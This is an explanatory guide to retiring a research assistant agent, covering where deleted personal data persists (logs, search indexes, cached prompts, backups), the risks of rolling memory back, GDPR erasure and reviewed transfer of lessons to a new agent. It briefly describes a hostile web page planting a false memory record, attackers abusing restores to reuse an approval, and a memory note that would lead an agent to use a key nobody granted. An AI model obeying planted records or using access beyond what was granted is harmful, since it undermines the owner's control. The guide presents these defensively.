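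Instinct's *Privacy Policy* treats revoking access and deleting data as separate steps. Users can disconnect Google in the settings or by telling the agent to do it, and they can request deletion of what Instinct collected or delete their Instinct account. Disconnecting alone therefore doesn't delete the data Instinct already has. Disconnecting on Google's own page is safer than asking the agent, because Google will then refuse the token whatever the agent does.

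Copies can also become training data. Instinct does not train models on data it receives directly from Google Workspace, but it may train on other things users give it unless they opt out. Opting out applies only to future training, and the company may keep using models it has already trained. A researcher who pasted an interview into the chat in May and opted out in June may be unable to withdraw it.

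### Tracing one deleted fact

Suppose Dana asks the researcher to remove what the agent has stored about her chemotherapy. The researcher deletes the line from MEMORY.md and the agent stops mentioning it, but at least seven other copies may remain.

The raw session log still contains Dana's email, because the software recorded it when the agent opened the inbox. A daily summary contains the line "Dana away for treatment until June", which a search for "chemotherapy" would miss. To find such summaries reliably, the software has to record each summary's source.

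The search index is a third place where deleted records can remain. Many memory systems turn each record into a list of numbers so that the agent can find records with similar meanings, and they may store the original text with the numbers. When a user deletes a record, some indexes only hide it until the next rebuild. Ding and colleagues call this a retrieval edit, not an erasure. They propose that persistent agents follow a rule of deletion propagation, under which deleting a record also deletes everything derived from it.

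Cached prompts are harder to inspect. To avoid processing the same opening text repeatedly, software can save the model's internal calculations for that text and reload them later. If the text mentioned Dana's illness, the saved state may contain that information too. Lin and colleagues cite a system that sometimes made a different decision when it reused a saved state than when it recomputed the state from the same visible text, because the saved state carried information from the context in which it was built. The researcher should therefore discard the cache as well as checking that the visible prompt is clean.

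The agent may also have learned a skill from the episode, such as a scheduling procedure that avoids Thursdays "while Dana is in treatment". Deleting the original note does not remove this procedure or any later ones the agent based on it. Deletion is even harder in some experimental systems, which store memory as a table of numbers that changes with every update. These systems have no separate note to delete, and Lin and colleagues point out that correcting a fact requires evidence of which updates led the system to recall it.

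Last April's backup contains all of these copies. Editing every backup is usually impractical, so the researcher can let old backups expire on a fixed date and keep a list of deletions to repeat after any restore. The list should identify records by number so that it doesn't preserve the deleted facts.

Finally, the model's provider received the note in every prompt that included it, and deleting the conversation may not remove what the provider derived from it. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary built from a deleted ChatGPT conversation can survive for another 30 days. Google says it does not train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox. But Engadget's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* explains that if the user connects Workspace apps to Google's Search services, Google may train on summaries,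 excerpts and inferences drawn from the user's emails and files.

None of this affects the message in which the agent told the co-author about the chemotherapy. That copy is in the co-author's mailbox, so the researcher can only ask the co-author to delete it. An honest reply to Dana would list which copies the researcher has deleted, which will expire and when, and which the researcher cannot delete.

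### Dangers of restoring an earlier state

When an agent's memory has gone wrong, the obvious repair is to roll it back to a copy from before the problem, but few systems support this. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored state. Rollback can also cause new problems, because it changes the agent's records but doesn't undo what the agent has done in the world.

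Suppose the software saves a snapshot at 9:00, when the agent's task list includes paying Participant 14 €30. At 10:00 the agent pays her and marks the task as done. At 11:00 a hostile web page plants a false record, and the researcher restores the 9:00 snapshot. This removes the false record, but it also removes the mark showing that the task was done, so the agent pays her again.

The payment service can prevent a duplicate payment if each payment has a unique reference and the service rejects any reference it has already processed. The software should build the reference from the task itself, such as "interview study, Participant 14, first interview". If it generates a random reference for each attempt, the service will treat the second payment as new. Services may also store references for only a limited time, so the researcher should compare the restored task list with the payment and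 mail records before restarting the agent.

A restore can revive a permission in the same way. If the researcher approved a single message to the whole mailing list and the agent has sent it, the 9:00 snapshot still shows that approval as unused. The credential broker should therefore count used approvals outside the agent's memory, where a restore cannot reset the count. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new target for attackers. One reason may be that an attacker who could trigger restores could use a single approval many times.

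Restoring a snapshot can also undo a deletion. Lin and colleagues note that a restore may recover useful records but still conflict with a later request for erasure. If Dana had asked at 9:30 to have her note removed, restoring the 9:00 snapshot would bring it back, which is why the researcher needs the list of deletions.

The researcher could instead remove only the false record and everything derived from it, leaving the day's other work intact. This requires a reliable log of what each item was derived from. Restoring a full snapshot doesn't require such a log, so it is safer when nobody knows how far the false record has spread.

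### Erasure and the audit trail

Dana's request is easy to grant because the study doesn't need her diagnosis. Suppose instead that Participant 14 withdraws and asks the researcher to erase her data. The ethics committee may still want to see what the agent sent her, when she withdrew and whether the messages stopped. Nobody can check this if the researcher deletes everything, but keeping everything would leave her withdrawal with little effect.

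The EU's GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but with exceptions that include records the law requires and research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. These exceptions cover only the data necessary for those purposes. For example, a list of dates is enough to prove that messages stopped on 3 June, without a transcript of what she said about her hospital.

The best remedy is to store the agent's actions separately from the study's content from the start. The action log can record that at 14:02 the agent used the project's mail token to send approved text number 3 to Participant 14. Messages and interviews go in a second store, and the table linking participant numbers to names goes in a third. If Participant 14 withdraws, the researcher deletes her content and her row in the table, and the log still shows what the agent did. The log may still count as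 personal data, particularly in a small study where the dates alone could identify someone.

Scrambling names or phone numbers with a hash function does not reliably hide them. The function turns a phone number into a code that nobody can directly reverse, but anyone can run every possible number through it and look for a match. A computer that tests a billion numbers a second can try all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in about ten seconds. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

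If the software encrypts each participant's records under a separate key, destroying one key makes that person's records unreadable in every backup. This method fails if a copy of the key survives, and it doesn't affect summaries that the agent stored without encryption.

Some records will have to stay readable, for example while a complaint is open. The researcher can move them to an archive that no agent can open, with a named person in charge and a date for deletion. The participant should hear about this before she joins the study.

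### Reviewed transfer

A reviewed transfer can carry over code, methods and general lessons as readable files. Each file lists its source, its reviewer and its purpose in the new study. The transfer excludes secrets, personal data and the old agent's instruction files.

The files have to be readable because a reviewer cannot judge a search index or a saved model state. Recording the source of each lesson lets the reviewer check it against the original work, and a lesson from an unknown web page should not carry over to the next project. Requiring a specific purpose keeps the collection small, since nearly everything might be useful.

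Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are a special case because the software treats their contents as instructions from the owner. After the agent has edited such a file for months, one harmful line among hundreds would be easy to overlook. The researcher should write new instructions from a template and retype any old rules worth keeping.

Here is how a reviewer might decide on five entries from the interview agent's memory:

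| Entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The cleaning script overwrites its input. Copy the file first." | Transfer | It concerns code that the new study will use, and the reviewer can confirm it by running the script on a test file. |
| "The transcription tool drops the word 'not'. It turned Participant 9's 'I did not report it' into 'I did report it'." | Transfer the first sentence only | The lesson is useful once the reviewer has checked it against the audio. The example reveals what a participant said. |
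| "Participant 14 prefers calls after 8 pm because of her hospital shifts." | Leave behind | It is personal data with no purpose in a study of school meals. |
| "The key for the survey site is in the old settings file and still works." | Leave behind and cancel the key | It leads the new agent to access that nobody granted it. It also shows that the fourth closing step failed. |
| "The researcher lets me email participants without review." | Leave behind | Any permission belonged to the old study. The researcher can grant a new one in the software that checks each message. |

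The second entry shows why a person should be able to edit the text as well as accept or reject it. Having the old agent write a clean summary would be quicker, but the summary could include a planted record, and Ding and colleagues warn that condensing records can delete the exact date or identifier a later task needs. The original can stay in the archive in case the researcher needs to check it.

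Reviewing 200 entries at two minutes each would take almost seven hours. The researcher can avoid much of this work by starting the new agent without any of the old agent's entries and searching the archive only when the new agent struggles with something the old one had solved. The new agent should have read-only access to the transferred files, so that they stay as the reviewer approved them.

### Closing a social-media account

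A public account involves people with no connection to the researcher's files. Some follow it, some have sent it private messages, and a few may be waiting for a reply.

The researcher should first stop the agent from posting, then publish a notice in their own words. The notice should say when the account will close, who will answer questions afterwards and whether a new account will replace it. Participants still waiting for an answer need a personal message, since they may never see the public notice. A few weeks between the notice and the closure would give people time to respond.

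On most large platforms, people who followed the old project's account have to follow the new one themselves, although Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, lets an owner move followers to a new account. If the laboratory keeps the same account for another study, the profile should state the change of purpose, so that nobody answers a question about school meals thinking it is part of the interviews.

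The researcher should sort the account's private messages before giving anyone else the password. They can export messages that record consent or withdrawal, delete the others where the platform allows it, and tell correspondents if a new team will be able to read any that remain. Deleting a conversation may remove only the project's copy.

Scheduling tools may have permission to post to the social-media account, and the researcher can remove them on the account's connected-apps page. The agent may also have used the account to log in to other websites. Deleting it could lock the researcher out of those sites, so the researcher first needs to set up another login method for each site or close the account there.

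The new holder of a transferred account should replace the password, recovery address, phone number and backup codes, then end all other sessions. If only the password is changed, someone with access to the old recovery address could still take the account back.

Deleting an account that nobody will use can be riskier than keeping it. Some platforms eventually release a deleted account's username, and an impostor could register it and write to former participants under a name they recognise. The laboratory can instead keep the account locked, with the closing notice at the top and no agent or app connected. Someone then has to maintain the recovery details for years, so this makes sense mainly for accounts that participants trusted with private matters.

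### What current products offer

Claude comes closest to the separation this procedure needs because it keeps a separate memory for each project (Bonifacic, 2026, *How to edit Claude's memory*). Users can edit or delete individual topics, choose whether memory includes sensitive ones, and pause memory or reset it permanently. They can also use incognito chats, which stay out of memory. The permanent reset suits the end of a project if the researcher has first exported the necessary records.

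OpenAI added a project-only memory setting to ChatGPT in August 2025. When it is on, chats in a project can draw on one another but not on memories from outside the project, and chats outside cannot draw on the project. The owner chose the setting when creating the project, so it was little help to someone who first thought of it when closing the project.

Such settings separate the assistant's memories but not its access to accounts and tools. If the researcher connects the same mailbox to two projects, the assistant can read either project's mail while working on the other.

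The pages that show owners what an assistant remembers have improved, but they may not be complete. ChatGPT's Memory Summary may leave out things it remembers from past chats (Komando, 2026, *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you*). Google recently gave Gemini a similar page, which Ellis (2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*) writes shows exactly what Gemini knows about a user in a single window. There is reason to doubt this, because Jarin and colleagues recovered more from assistants than the assistants' memory pages displayed. Their tests predate Gemini's new page, so someone would have to repeat them to find out whether it is more complete.

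Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let users download their conversations in 2025. A download is useful for the archive, but it mixes general lessons with personal data, so giving it to a new agent unread is a bad idea. OpenClaw's memory is even easier to export because it is a folder of text files that the owner can copy in seconds, but this also makes it easy to carry an entire project into the next one by accident. The owner also has to delete OpenClaw's session transcripts separately from the memory files.

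With any of these products, deletion is simpler if each project has its own account. For example, deleting an Instinct account removes the information that Instinct collected from Google Workspace. A researcher who used one account for both studies could not remove the interview data this way without also closing the assistant for the school meals study.
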